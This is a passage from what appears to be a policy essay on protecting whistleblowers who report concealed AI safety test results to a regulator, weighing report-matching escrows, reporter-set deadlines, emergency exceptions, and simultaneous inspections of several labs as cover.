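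The Bangladeshi survey is also discouraging. Of the teams where at least one worker had been sexually harassed, the researchers estimated that only 8% had a second victim. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. These estimates are based on only about seven workers per team, so they probably miss some victims. The researchers still concluded that requiring several people to come forward would miss most cases.

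An escrow is therefore better suited to concerns that many people share. If 900 staff had read about the test result and each had a 1% chance of reporting, at least two would almost certainly report, and the lab would have hundreds of suspects.

### Urgent risks

Both approaches protect the reporter by making the response to her report weaker or slower. This may be acceptable for a misleading paragraph in a safety report, which a regulator can correct three months later. But if the concealed test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the lab planned to release the model in two weeks, a quarterly inspection would come too late, and an escrow might hold the only warning until after the release.

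The analyst should be able to choose, as she can with Psst, whether to wait for a match or have someone read her report immediately. An escrow could also let her set a deadline. If nobody else had reported by the Friday before the release, her report would go to the regulator on its own. She would have to set the deadline when she submitted the report, or take the risk of visiting the site again later.

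The regulator also needs an exception for emergencies, and it should tell reporters about this exception in advance. It cannot promise both that one report will change the chance of inspection by at most ten percentage points and that it will act on any credible warning of a catastrophe. Someone who believes the first promise might report an urgent danger without realising that the regulator would act on it the next morning.

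In an emergency, the regulator could still provide some cover by inspecting all five leading labs on the same day and asking each for the same records. This would cost five times as much as a single inspection, but it would not delay the urgent one. The labs might guess that someone had reported, but an innocent lab would have no reason to think it was the target. The lab that had concealed the result would be more likely to suspect that it was, and the analyst's cover would depend on the regulator having other possible reasons to ask for the records.
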